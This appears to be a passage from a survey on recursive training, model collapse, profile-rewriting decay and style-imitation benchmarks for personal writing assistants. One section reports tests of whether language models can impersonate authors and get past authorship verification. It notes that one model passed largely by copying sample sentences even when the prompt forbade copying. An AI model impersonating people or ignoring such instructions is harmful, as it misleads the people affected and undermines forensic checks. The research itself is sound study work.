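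### How far the guarantee reaches

When preferences can change, the proof that there is a single outcome requires η(*L_p* + 2*L_w*) < 1, where η is the picks' share of the training data. *L_p* limits how much a change in the model's output can alter the picks, and *L_w* does the same for a change in the preference. Wei and colleagues derive *L_p* = 2exp(2τ)(2 + exp(2τ)) and *L_w* = 2τexp(4τ). At τ = 1 these are about 139 and 109, so the proof applies only if the picks make up less than about 1/357 of the training data, or 0.28%.

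The condition is far too strict to use as a practical rule. At τ = 0, users pick at random and selection has no effect, so any amount of reference data eventually brings the model to the reference mix, yet the condition limits picks to 17% of the training data. In the experiments with 90% reference data, the share of picks was about a billion times the limit for τ = 5, and the output still stayed near even.

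The real limit on η for the plain and polished drafts is 1/(1 + τ/2), assuming the user chooses from a very large number of drafts and the reference set is evenly mixed. There is a single outcome when η is at or below this limit, however fast preferences drift. The paper does not include this calculation.

| Sharpness τ | How often users pick a draft with reward 1 over one with reward 0 | Limit on picks in the proof | Limit on picks in the two-draft example |
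|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% | below 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.28% | 67% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.003% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 1 in 10 billion | 29% |

In the six-month mailbox, 60% of the emails are co-written. If the user accepted all of those drafts unchanged, and the unaided emails stayed half plain and half polished, the mailbox would have one stable outcome at τ = 1, an even mix. At τ = 2 it would have two, with 71% or 29% polished drafts, and the assistant's early drafts could determine which one it reached. A small amount of unaided text doesn't prevent this, because if only 10% of the training data were unaided, the assistant would settle at about 91% polished or 91% plain even at τ = 1.

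### A minimum share for each kind of text

Reference data also offers a simpler protection, which holds whether or not the system settles down. Whatever users pick, each kind of output makes up at least (1 − η) times its reference share in every training batch. Wei and colleagues use this worst case to design the lowest-cost reference mix. In their image experiment, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output, and they assigned these images costs of 25 to 30 units, compared with 1 for an airplane.

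The lowest-cost solution used 67% picks. Reference images filled the other third of each batch, so each of the four protected classes had to make up about 24% of the reference images to reach 8% of the batch. Automobiles, which also cost 1 unit, made up the rest of the reference images. After 20 rounds with a preference for airplanes, the four protected classes had shares between 8.4% and 11.3%. An even reference mix that filled half of each batch cost slightly less but left all four classes below 8%. When the even mix filled 80% of each batch, all four stayed above 8%, but it cost about one and a half times as much as the 67% solution.

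The method worked less well for text. Wei and colleagues wanted world news to make up 15% of GPT-2's output, but the model reached only about 37.5% of the level the theory predicted. To compensate, they raised the target in the calculation to 40%, but the final share was still only 14%. A minimum share in the training data guarantees the same share in the output only if the model learns the mix accurately.

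Likewise, if a quarter of each batch is text that one user wrote unaided, and 40% of that text is plain, at least 10% of the batch is plain. The other three quarters can still come from misleading picks. In the image experiments of *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data did not protect a model against people who deliberately picked outputs that others would dislike.

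### Chance losses in one person's record

Wei and colleagues represent all users by one preference vector and leave separate groups to future work. Zhao and colleagues allow for different tastes but average them before the model retrains. In either case, a shared assistant can stop writing plain drafts that a minority still wants. The equations could also describe one user with a personal model, but they assume unlimited data, whereas one person may accept only 60 drafts a month.

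With so few drafts, a form can disappear without anyone selecting against it. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) separates this random loss, which it calls drift, from selection. The term comes from genetics, where a rare variant can vanish from a small population by chance. If a form has frequency *p* and a model generates *M* independent samples, the chance that none of them contains the form is (1 − *p*)^*M*.

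Suppose a user ends 1% of their emails with a particular joke, and the assistant has learned to use it at the same rate. If they write 60 emails together in a month, the chance that none includes the joke is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. If none does, an assistant that learned only from those emails could never produce the joke again. In a public collection of 100,000 emails, the chance of losing the joke this way would be practically zero.

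Riis shows that in a loop that receives no outside text, a form filling *k* of the *M* places in the record eventually disappears with probability 1 − *k*/*M*, and otherwise fills them all. A joke in 6 of 600 emails would therefore disappear 99% of the time. Replacing only part of the record in each round delays the loss but doesn't change these odds. To illustrate the speed, Riis trains a simple model, which predicts each word from the previous two, on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and then repeatedly on its own output. After twelve rounds, 47% of the original vocabulary remained when each round replaced all the text, and 86% remained when each round replaced a quarter of it.

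Unaided writing can bring the joke back. A user who writes 40 unaided emails a month and makes the joke in 1% of them has a 91% chance of using it at least once in six months. This helps an assistant that learns from the whole period, but one that retrieves five of those emails at random will miss the joke about 95% of the time.

Random variation can also hide the effect of selection in a small record. If selection multiplies the odds of polished drafts by 1.2, their expected share rises from 50% to 54.5% in one round. Among 60 accepted drafts, chance alone typically moves the share up or down by about 6.5 percentage points. Selection becomes visible only over several rounds, because it shifts the share in the same direction each time. If most users prefer polished drafts, selection also makes their models converge, whereas random loss removes different phrases from different users' records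 and so can make each model less accurate without making the models more alike.

Selection can also preserve unusual text. In Riis's model, publishing statistically typical text gradually removes complex structure, while rules that reward quality, correctness or novelty can sustain it. A user who values the joke could protect it by favoring drafts that include it, but only while the assistant still writes such drafts. If the user's picks multiply the joke's odds by 1.2, the chance of losing it in the first month falls only from 55% to 49%.

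## Experiments that retrain language models on generated and mixed text

The random loss that can remove a joke from one user's record also affects traits nobody would notice in a single email, such as how much a person's sentence lengths vary. Researchers often study this loss using a bell curve, because it is simple enough for them to work out exactly what happens when a model learns from its own output.

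### A bell curve trained on its own samples

Suppose a user's sentence lengths roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 12 words and a standard deviation of 4. A program takes the lengths of 100 of these sentences and fits a bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the average and variance that make the sample most probable. It then draws 100 new lengths from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats the process.

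The fitted variance is the mean squared distance of the samples from their own average. The samples are closer overall to that average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is slightly too small on average. The expected variance of each new curve is 1 − 1/*n* times that of the one before, where *n* is the number of samples. With *n* = 100, an average of about 61% of the variance is left after 50 rounds. A few runs with unusually wide curves raise that average, and a typical run keeps only about 37%.

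The center of the curve wanders too. After 50 rounds it is typically about 2.5 words away from 12, in either direction.

Variance shrinks faster when the model is refitted to fewer samples. A model refitted every month to 60 emails would keep about 82% of its expected variance after a year, and one refitted to five emails would keep 7%.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, the usual textbook correction, keeps the expected variance constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the spread in a typical run still goes to zero, in a number of rounds roughly proportional to *n*. They also found that when each round replaces all the text, the time a word survives grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred at the start. By their formula, the chance of surviving twelve rounds is about 14% for a phrase that occurred once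 and 58% for one that occurred six times, while one that occurred 60 times is almost certain to survive.

### Why a biased fit does more harm

Random errors partly cancel because they go in both directions. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) compares a fit that has only random errors with one that also errs in the same direction every round. In its example, the spread is fixed and each round adds 1/√*n* standard deviations to the estimated average, where *n* is the number of samples per round. With *n* = 100, this shift is a tenth of a standard deviation, about the size of the random error in one round.

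After 50 rounds, the random errors add up to about 0.7 standard deviations and the bias to 5. For the user with 12-word sentences, that is about 3 words of random movement and 20 words of bias.

More data in each round can prevent the damage, but a biased fit needs much more. Xu and colleagues show that the sample size has to grow slightly faster than the number of rounds when the fit is unbiased, and faster than the square of that number when it has this bias. At that rate, a user who accepted 60 drafts in the first month would have to accept more than 8,600 in the twelfth.

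A personal assistant's pull toward the generic style is a bias of this kind. Because the pull is toward the same style for every user, it can make personal models more alike, which random error doesn't do.

### Replacing old text or keeping it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made model collapse widely known. They trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output, and rare content gradually disappeared. This happened in Gaussian mixture models, simple image generators and a language model, OPT-125m. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, summarize the three causes Shumailov and colleagues identified: samples are finite, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best approximation the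 model could represent.

In the basic version of this experiment, each round of training discards all earlier text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, instead kept the original human text and added each generation's output to it. The models' error leveled off, whereas it kept growing when new text replaced the old.

In the bell curve example, keeping old data helps so much because each round's new samples make up a shrinking share of the total, so later mistakes have little influence. If every round adds 100 samples, the new ones are half the data in round two but only a fiftieth in round 50. Ott's master's thesis *Context Collapse* (2025) gives a formula for the share of the original variance expected to remain after any number of rounds. It is about 98% with 100 samples a round and 70% with five, even though the share of real samples falls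 toward zero.

Keeping old data is less effective against bias. If the fit is off by a tenth of a standard deviation in the same direction every round, the average moves by about 0.45 standard deviations in 50 rounds, compared with 5 when new data replaces the old. The error still grows without bound, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does.

Accumulating data has other limits. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero, but also constructs artificial cases in which models collapse arbitrarily fast despite it. Training on all the accumulated data also takes more and more compute. Kazdan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained each generation on a fixed-size sample of that data. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, summarize the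 result as a slow decline. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), citing the same group, notes that a model trained on accumulated data ends up worse than one trained on real data alone.

An assistant that learns from the whole mailbox is close to the accumulation case, and one that learns only from the last six months is closer to replacement. Neither is an exact match, because a mailbox also gains new emails written without the assistant every month, and the only assistant drafts it contains are those the user accepted. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left fresh human data and human filtering to future work.

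### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement about how dangerous these loops are comes from the word "collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, argue that researchers use the word for different outcomes. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already found at least four such outcomes in the literature: error that grows without limit, output concentrated in one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and artifacts that get stronger each round.

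A simulation by Xu and colleagues met two definitions of model collapse, one because variance shrank in most runs and the other because it grew enormously in a few. They repeatedly refitted the variance of a bell curve with a known average, using 100 samples a round, and ran the loop 10,000 times. After 100 rounds, about 10% of runs had lost at least 95% of their variance, and after 500 rounds over 70% had. The few runs with growing variance greatly increased the average squared error, and in the most extreme one the variance reached more than 10,000 times its original value.

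A user has one assistant, so what happens in most runs matters more to them than an average dominated by rare runs. Xu and colleagues make the same argument about developers of large models, who can't practically repeat the whole process thousands of times.

Researchers also disagree about how much human text is enough. Schaeffer and colleagues contrast the accumulation results with the stricter view that generated text does lasting damage unless its share shrinks toward zero. Both positions can be right, because an error can stop growing and still be permanent. The mailbox profile had this kind of error when it settled near 14.6 words for a user who writes 12.

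### Human text with a few words replaced

Co-written text mixes human and generated words, often within one sentence. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied mixtures of whole human and generated documents, as well as human documents that a model had edited.

For the first part, they trained small language models from scratch on 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with different shares of human and generated text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On business emails from Enron, a GPT-2 model trained only on human text had a perplexity of 23.5, and one trained only on generated text had 67.0. Every mixture of the two had a perplexity of 30.3 or lower.

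Even a modest amount of human text therefore prevented most of the damage. The generated text came from Cosmopedia, which is mostly textbook-style material, so part of the gap probably reflects a lack of emails in the training data rather than machine authorship. Each model also trained only once, so the experiment had no loop.

Zhu and colleagues then tested an alternative called token-level editing. A language model computes the probability of each token in a human text given the tokens before it. If the probability is at least 0.99, the method draws a replacement from the model's eight most likely tokens. It leaves all other tokens unchanged, which preserves the unusual words that generated text tends to lack.

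Editing the data provably limits the error of a linear model that has *d* inputs and trains on *m* examples with noise variance σ². If the model repeatedly trains on its own unedited output, its error after *t* rounds is *t* × σ²*d*/(*m* − *d* − 1), which grows without limit. With editing, the error never exceeds 2σ²*d*/(*m* − *d* − 1). The experiments with language models included only one round of editing, so they don't test whether the error stays limited over many rounds.

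In those experiments, editing the training text usually raised scores a little. OLMo-1B, a small open model, averaged 38.8 on five biomedical tests after further training on the original text and 40.9 after training on the edited version. For the larger Llama-3-8B, the scores were 56.0 and 56.5.

The method probably changed very few tokens, because a token with a probability of 0.99 will usually be redrawn unchanged. In the biomedical text, 27% of tokens had a probability of at least 0.9. Even if all of those had passed the 0.99 threshold, fewer than 3 tokens in 1,000 would have changed. This estimate is not in the paper and assumes that the method draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities.

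An assistant that polishes a user's draft often replaces an unusual phrase with a more common one. Zhu and colleagues came closer to this when they replaced tokens whose probability was at most 0.1, about a third of the biomedical text. The average score was 35.7, compared with 38.7 for the standard setting in the same runs. This fits the idea that rare words are worth protecting, but the low threshold also changed far more tokens, so the lower score could come from the kind of edit or the amount. Scores also vary between runs, and the standard setting's scores of 40.9 in the main experiment and 38.7 here differ by as much as the benefit of editing.

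### Pools with 25% and 50% human text

Liu and Han tested human text in an actual retraining loop, using eight open models with one to three billion parameters. In each of five generations, the models continued short prompts taken from human text, and Liu and Han mixed the results into a pool of 2,100 texts. Each model then trained on the whole pool, starting again from its original weights, and wrote the next generation's texts.

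They measured drift by using a separate model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then comparing each model's average with its starting point. They also counted 20 common function words, such as "the" and "of". When all eight models contributed equally to a pool with no human text, these words fell from 211 to 78 per 1,000 words. The texts lost articles and pronouns and often ended in chains of loosely related words, but they didn't become repetitive.

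The tests with human text started from a pool in which one model, Phi-2, had generated half the texts. A new selection of human web text and book excerpts then filled part of the pool in each generation.

| Human share of the pool | Reduction in drift after five generations | Delay compared with a second run without human text |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 0.7 generations |
| 50% | 42% | 1.7 generations |

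Each share of human text was tested in only one run, so the exact figures are uncertain. The models still drifted in almost the same direction as before, and the human text mainly slowed the drift. Five generations are too few to show whether the models would eventually have stopped at a different point.

The direction of the change came from the settings used to generate text. Liu and Han had applied penalties that make a model less likely to reuse a token, and function words are the tokens repeated most often. Without the penalties, the models began at 302 function words per 1,000 and the rate rose in each of the next four generations, while the texts became repetitive. Like the bias in the bell-curve example, the penalties pushed the text slightly in the same direction every round. A personal assistant could have a similar bias if, for example, its developer instructs it to open every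 email with a friendly sentence.

The other models didn't move toward the one that wrote the most, either. When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, they ended up farther from its style than when all models contributed equally. Liu and Han suggest that models converge on a dominant one only if its influence builds up, which couldn't happen in the weights here because every generation restarted from the original ones. A developer would have the same safeguard if they retrained a user's adapter from scratch each month instead of continuing to train the old one.

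The differences between the eight models stayed about the same over five generations when measured with one text-comparison model, but shrank by about four fifths when measured with another. The results of a study of homogenization among personal models could also depend on the measure used.

### From shared pools to one mailbox

A user who accepts 60 drafts a month provides far less text than the 2,100 pieces in Liu and Han's pool. A bell curve fitted to so few samples would be noisy, but a personal model starts from a base model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. A phrase missing from the user's emails may therefore become rare in the drafts without becoming impossible to produce.

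The strong base model reduces noise but biases the personal model toward a generic style. Suppose that style, with its 18-word sentences, counts as much in training as 20 emails, and the user supplies 60 emails whose sentences average 12 words. The personal model's sentences would then average 13.5 words, a quarter of the way to 18. If its drafts replaced all the user's emails in each later round, the average would reach about 16.6 words after five rounds. Small adapters may limit how far a model can move from its base. This would protect its general abilities but could also strengthen the bias. Liu and Han updated all of their models' weights, so their results don't show whether small adapters have this effect.

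The human text in a mailbox is also better suited to the purpose than the general web pages and books that Liu and Han mixed in, because a user's unaided emails show exactly the style that the personal model is supposed to learn. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) studied networks of models that learn from one another and proved that, in a wide range of cases, a model collapses only if unstable sources can reach it. A model can avoid collapse even when it trains entirely on generated text, provided that text comes from a stable source. A user whose style hardly changes could be such a source, though picking up the assistant's habits would make the user less stable.

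Users can also reject or correct a bad draft before it enters the mailbox, a step that none of the experiments in this section include. In the models of selection, these choices can also magnify a slight preference. The experiments mostly mix whole documents, each either human-written or generated, so a draft sentence in which a user has changed three words fits neither category.

### Collapse through context

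An assistant's written profile of its user can deteriorate even if the weights stay fixed, because a language model rewrites the profile as new material arrives.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, observed an abrupt drop in accuracy on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an AI agent completes tasks in simulated apps such as email. After each step, a language model rewrote all of the agent's notes. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues avoided this by storing the notes as separate entries and changing only the relevant ones.

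The decline can also be gradual. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and had it write notes on the lessons from correct solutions. They focused on 33 puzzles that the model had solved at least once in ten attempts without notes. After one pass of note-taking, it failed all ten attempts on a third of them, and after ten passes, that share was 40%. Its average accuracy fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after the tenth pass.

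The solutions were correct, so the rewriting caused the problem. GPT-5.4 always solved a smaller set of 19 puzzles without notes. Summarizing all the solutions together kept its accuracy on these puzzles at 100%, but updating the notes after each puzzle cut it to about half by the tenth round. Early mistakes can stay in the notes and affect every later version.

Newer models had the same problem when they could inspect, revise and delete their own notes. The table gives their accuracy on similar puzzles.

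| Model | Without notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models benefited from notes at first and then lost some or all of the gain. Only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better at the end than it had without notes.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the models sometimes grouped unrelated cases together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, or drew lessons that fit only the examples they had seen. All three errors could occur in a user's profile. For example, "writes two-line refusals to suppliers" might become "writes short emails" after a few updates, and the assistant would then be too brief with close colleagues. These errors could occur even if the user had written every email in the mailbox without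 the assistant's help.

These tests measured problem-solving, where wrong answers reveal a failure. A poor style profile can go unnoticed for longer, especially if the user accepts the drafts anyway. It is also unknown how fast such a profile deteriorates, because a few stable facts about a person may be easier to preserve than lessons about puzzles.

Ott uses the term "context collapse" for a different failure, within a single answer. In Ott's example, a small DeepSeek model started sensibly on a word problem about the profit from renovating a house but ended in nonsense, apparently because each new error became part of the text it was continuing. This is one example rather than a measurement, and it doesn't involve notes that carry over from one conversation to the next.

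Keeping the original records avoids the damage from repeated rewriting. In the puzzle experiments of Zhang, Lin and colleagues, agents that could keep the original solutions were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarize them every round. Agents with summaries turned off did equally well. For a personal assistant, this favors retrieving old emails over relying only on a profile, but the retrieved emails can still include the assistant's own drafts.

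## Benchmarks of how well personalized models represent a person

Repeated learning can only preserve or damage the assistant's existing picture of the user, so the initial accuracy of that picture matters. Benchmarks measure this accuracy at a single moment, which covers the assistant's part of one retraining round but not the user's. Some compare a model's text with a real person's writing, and others compare what a model claims about a person with what the person revealed.

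### Turning style into numbers

Two people can average the same number of words per sentence and still write very differently. A classic alternative to measuring sentence length is to count common words such as "the" and "and", which depend less on the subject than nouns do. Burrows's Delta, named after the literary scholar John Burrows, uses these counts to compare two texts. It scores each word by taking its rate in a text, subtracting the average rate across many writers, and dividing by the standard deviation across those writers. Delta is the average absolute difference between the two texts' scores.

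The rates in this example are invented and are per 1,000 words.

| Word | Average across writers (standard deviation) | User's own emails | Assistant's drafts | Colleague's emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 (10) | 40 | 55 | 45 |
| and | 25 (5) | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| I | 20 (10) | 35 | 15 | 20 |

The user's scores are −1, −1 and 1.5, and the drafts' scores are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. The differences are 1.5, 2 and 2, so Delta is about 1.8. Delta between the user and the colleague is 1.0, so the colleague writes more like the user than the assistant does. Real analyses typically use a hundred or more words.

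A style embedding replaces the word counts with a list of numbers produced by a neural network. The network learns to give similar lists to texts by the same author and different lists to texts by different authors. One widely used network, LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations), was trained on Reddit posts. Researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

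A common test of such a measure is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that a random pair of texts by the same author gets a higher similarity score than a random pair by different authors, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two same-author pairs score 0.8 and 0.6, and two different-author pairs score 0.7 and 0.4, the same-author pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75.

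Authorship verification uses the similarity score to decide whether one person wrote both texts. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) compared six embeddings on Amazon reviews of about 700 words, and a version of LUAR did best, with an AUC of 0.96. The average distance (1 minus the similarity) was 0.20 between reviews by the same person and 0.37 between reviews by different people, and the cutoff that best separated the two groups was 0.26. A related task, authorship attribution, picks the most likely author from a list of candidates.

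### Topic, genre, length and time

These measures can be affected by things other than style. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models imitate 400 everyday authors. In one condition, the models received only a summary of what to write, with no samples of the author's writing. An attribution program still placed the right journalist among its top five guesses for 84% to 88% of the generated news articles, compared with 10% for random guessing among the 50 journalists. The program probably recognized the different subjects the journalists covered.

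The instructions given to a model can also reveal an author's style. *PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026) first asked a model to write blog posts, each from the opening sentence of a real post. A second model judged that half of the results could be by the original blogger, although the first model had seen no other samples of the blogger's writing. When neutral summaries replaced the opening sentences, the share fell to 22%.

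Genre causes a similar problem, because people write differently in emails and in reports. Wang, Tripto and colleagues kept the samples and the generated text in the same genre, so their results don't show how well a model given someone's emails would write that person's reports.

Short texts contain too little evidence to measure a writer's style reliably. In Sawant's tests on real blog posts, LUAR's AUC was 0.76 when it compared single posts and 0.96 when it combined five. Style is even harder to measure in a 120-word email. Someone who uses "I" 20 times per 1,000 words would use it 2.4 times in such an email on average, and chance alone typically changes that count by about 1.5. That equals 13 uses per 1,000 words, which is more than the standard deviation between writers in the table above.

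People also change. In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) collected 6,086 academic abstracts, Reddit posts and news articles that 412 authors wrote between 2012 and 2024. They had three language models write counterparts to each text, on the same topic and of similar length. They then averaged each author's texts by year and added up the distances between the averages for consecutive years.

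Depending on the model, the writing of 75% to 85% of the authors changed more in meaning than that of their artificial counterparts. The share was 76% to 97% for features covering sentiment, readability and signs of personality. The models' writing usually changed more in word choice, where only 20% to 33% of the authors changed more than their counterparts. The results were similar when the models received yearly summaries of their own earlier output.

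This shows that a model's changing vocabulary is a poor sign that it is keeping up with someone. It doesn't show that a personal assistant would fail to keep up, because these models weren't meant to follow how a particular author developed. Some of the human texts also date from after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so a few of the authors may have had help from AI. A benchmark needs to compare an assistant's drafts with recent text the person wrote unaided, since old writing becomes outdated just as a locked sample does.

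### Imitation from a few samples

In their main experiment, Wang, Tripto and colleagues gave each of six models five random samples of an author's writing and a summary of the text to write. The table shows the results for one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash. An attribution counts as correct if the author is among the program's top five guesses, and verification compares the generated text with the real text it was based on.

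| Genre | Attribution, no samples | Attribution, five samples | Accepted as same author, no samples | Accepted as same author, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 88% | 92% | 94% | 97% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 19% | 36% | 53% | 66% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 10% | 21% |

For emails, the 96% acceptance rate is weak evidence of imitation, because the verification program also accepted 86% of emails by a model that had seen no samples. Attribution gives better evidence of learning, because five samples doubled the rate at which the attribution program matched the model's emails to the person being imitated. The program matched real emails to their writers 80% of the time, and the model came part of the way to that rate. For blogs, the model came less than halfway to the 96% rate for real posts.

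Increasing the number of samples from two to ten changed the results little. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made imitation worse, and for emails the average attribution rate of three models fell from 69% to 36%. Wang, Tripto and colleagues suggest that samples on one topic show less of an author's range. An assistant that retrieves old emails by topic, as many do, may therefore choose examples that have relevant content but represent the user's style poorly.

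Sawant's benchmark, PersonalBench, covers 50 bloggers and uses LUAR as its main measure. An open model, Qwen 3 32B, wrote five posts for each blogger under each of four conditions, for a total of 1,000. In the first condition, the model received only a summary. The second added five of the blogger's old posts; the third added a style profile that the model had written from up to ten posts; and the fourth added samples, style statistics, and posts by other bloggers that the model was supposed to avoid resembling.

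| Texts compared | Average LUAR similarity |
|---|---|
| Real posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Real posts by different bloggers | 0.626 |
| Generated and real posts, best personalized condition | 0.508 |
| Generated and real posts, no personalization | 0.484 |

By this measure, a post generated for a particular blogger resembled that blogger's writing less than a random other blogger's posts did. Personalization still had a detectable effect, since LUAR distinguished pairs of generated posts meant for the same blogger from pairs meant for different bloggers with an AUC of 0.918. The AUC for distinguishing the intended blogger from the others was only 0.632 when Sawant compared generated posts with real ones.

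Both numbers can be true because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a small but consistent difference is enough for a high value. Suppose two colleagues' own sentences average 10 and 20 words, and the assistant's drafts always average 17.5 for the first and 18.5 for the second. Sentence length would identify whose draft it was every time, which is an AUC of 1. But the first colleague's drafts are closer to the second colleague's writing than to the first's own, and the difference between the two has shrunk from ten words to one. A test that only measures whether personal models can be told apart would miss both the distortion and most of the homogenization.

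The size of the gap in PersonalBench is less certain than its existence. Real blog posts vary more in form than the two or three paragraphs the model had to write, which could make the gap look larger. The prompts for each blogger came from that blogger's own posts, so shared subjects may have contributed to the 0.918. In a smaller test with a second model, GLM-4 32B, every condition also scored below the similarity of two random bloggers. Both models are modest by the standards of late 2026.

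If the gap is real, every draft the user accepts adds some generic style to the mailbox, which supports the averaging model's assumption of a constant pull toward generic style. The strength of that pull can't be calculated from the similarity scores.

Sawant's results also show why it is risky to use a language model to judge a style profile. GLM-4 read each blogger's posts, picked five typical traits and checked new texts for them. Posts written from a style profile had 54% of the traits, compared with 43% for the bloggers' own posts. The profile-based posts scored higher because both the profile and the checklist came from a language model looking for noticeable habits. The checklist was also unstable, since GLM-4 typically repeated fewer than two of the five traits when it picked them again for the same blogger.

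### Impersonation and copying

Forensic linguists need to know whether a criminal could use a language model to pass as someone else. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite one person's emails, text messages or tweets in the style of another. The four kinds of prompt ranged from a single sentence to a detailed checklist of features. The texts failed to get past established verification methods, some of which rejected them more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. This was partly because GPT-4o used a more varied and less predictable vocabulary than the people it imitated.

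Gupta and Ishihara repeated this kind of test with six models available in January 2026. From over 2,000 Amazon reviewers, they chose the 100 whose style varied least. Each model read three of a person's reviews, about 2,100 words, and wrote a new one about a different type of product. A review passed if its distance from the samples was below the 0.26 cutoff.

Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed. Much of Gemini's success came from copying. With the simpler prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples, and a prompt that forbade copying only reduced this to 690. Gupta and Ishihara compared the reviewers' own texts with each other and found 58 identical sentences.

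The other models mostly erred in the opposite direction, repeating fewer of the reviewers' favorite phrases than the reviewers did, although such phrases are part of a person's style. People with a consistent style were easier to imitate, which suggests the results would be worse for typical users than for these 100. An unusual style made no reliable difference.

An assistant that retrieves old emails can distort a user's style by copying it, even without making it more generic. Each time the assistant reuses one of the user's sentences, the mailbox gains another copy, and the next search is more likely to find that sentence. A phrase the user wrote twice a year could start appearing regularly in their drafts, giving the assistant an exaggerated picture of the user based entirely on the user's own words.

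### Fine-tuning on an author's own works

The imitation tests above changed only the prompt. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) also tested fine-tuning. Professionally trained writers and language models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and readers compared them without knowing which were written by models.

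When the models had only prompts and samples, expert readers strongly preferred the imitations written by humans. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on each author's complete works reversed this preference, with an odds ratio of about 8 for faithfulness to the author's style and 1.9 for writing quality (1 would mean no preference). AI detectors flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

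Fine-tuning can therefore remove much of the generic style that prompting leaves behind. But the readers compared the model with human imitators, so the result doesn't show that its passages were as close to an author's own writing as another sample by that author would be. The authors had also published whole books, while a mailbox of 1,000 unaided emails of 120 words each holds 120,000 words, about as much as one long novel, and many of those words are greetings and routine phrases.

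There is less evidence for ordinary users. *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs* (Arefin and Hammad, 2026) summarizes earlier work on LaMP, a set of personalization tasks. In that work, combining retrieval with small adapters improved scores by about 16% on average over no personalization. Retrieval was most useful for people with little history, and adapters were most useful for people with more. These scores measure task performance, so they don't show how closely the text matches a person's style.

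The origin of the training text matters more with fine-tuning. The novelists wrote their own books, but a model fine-tuned on a Sent folder also learns from the sentences the assistant wrote. The detection results suggest that the fine-tuned model's new drafts would be harder to identify and filter out later.

### A history rewritten by a model

Arefin and Hammad's own experiment was about privacy, but it comes close to testing one round of the loop. They took the tweet histories of 250 users from LaMP and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rephrase one more tweet per user to fit that user's history. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then compared each rephrased tweet with the human-written version, using the user's real history, and chose the more personalized one.

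Next, Claude rewrote the histories, with instructions to remove signs of age and background, personal details, and cultural or specialist references, and to turn slang and abbreviations into formal prose. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the results, and Claude revised any that still contained such material. Claude then rephrased the same 250 tweets using the rewritten histories, while the judges still used the real ones.

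| Judge | Chose Claude's version, original history | Chose Claude's version, rewritten history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.6% | 22.4% |
| Average | 49.7% | 13.0% |

With the original histories, the judges chose Claude's version about as often as the human one. After one rewrite of the histories, they chose Claude's version much less often. Fifteen postgraduate students made the same kind of choice for one example in each condition. With the original text, five chose the model's version, seven chose the human one and three said both fit. With the rewritten text, none chose the model's version, 14 chose the human one and one said both fit.

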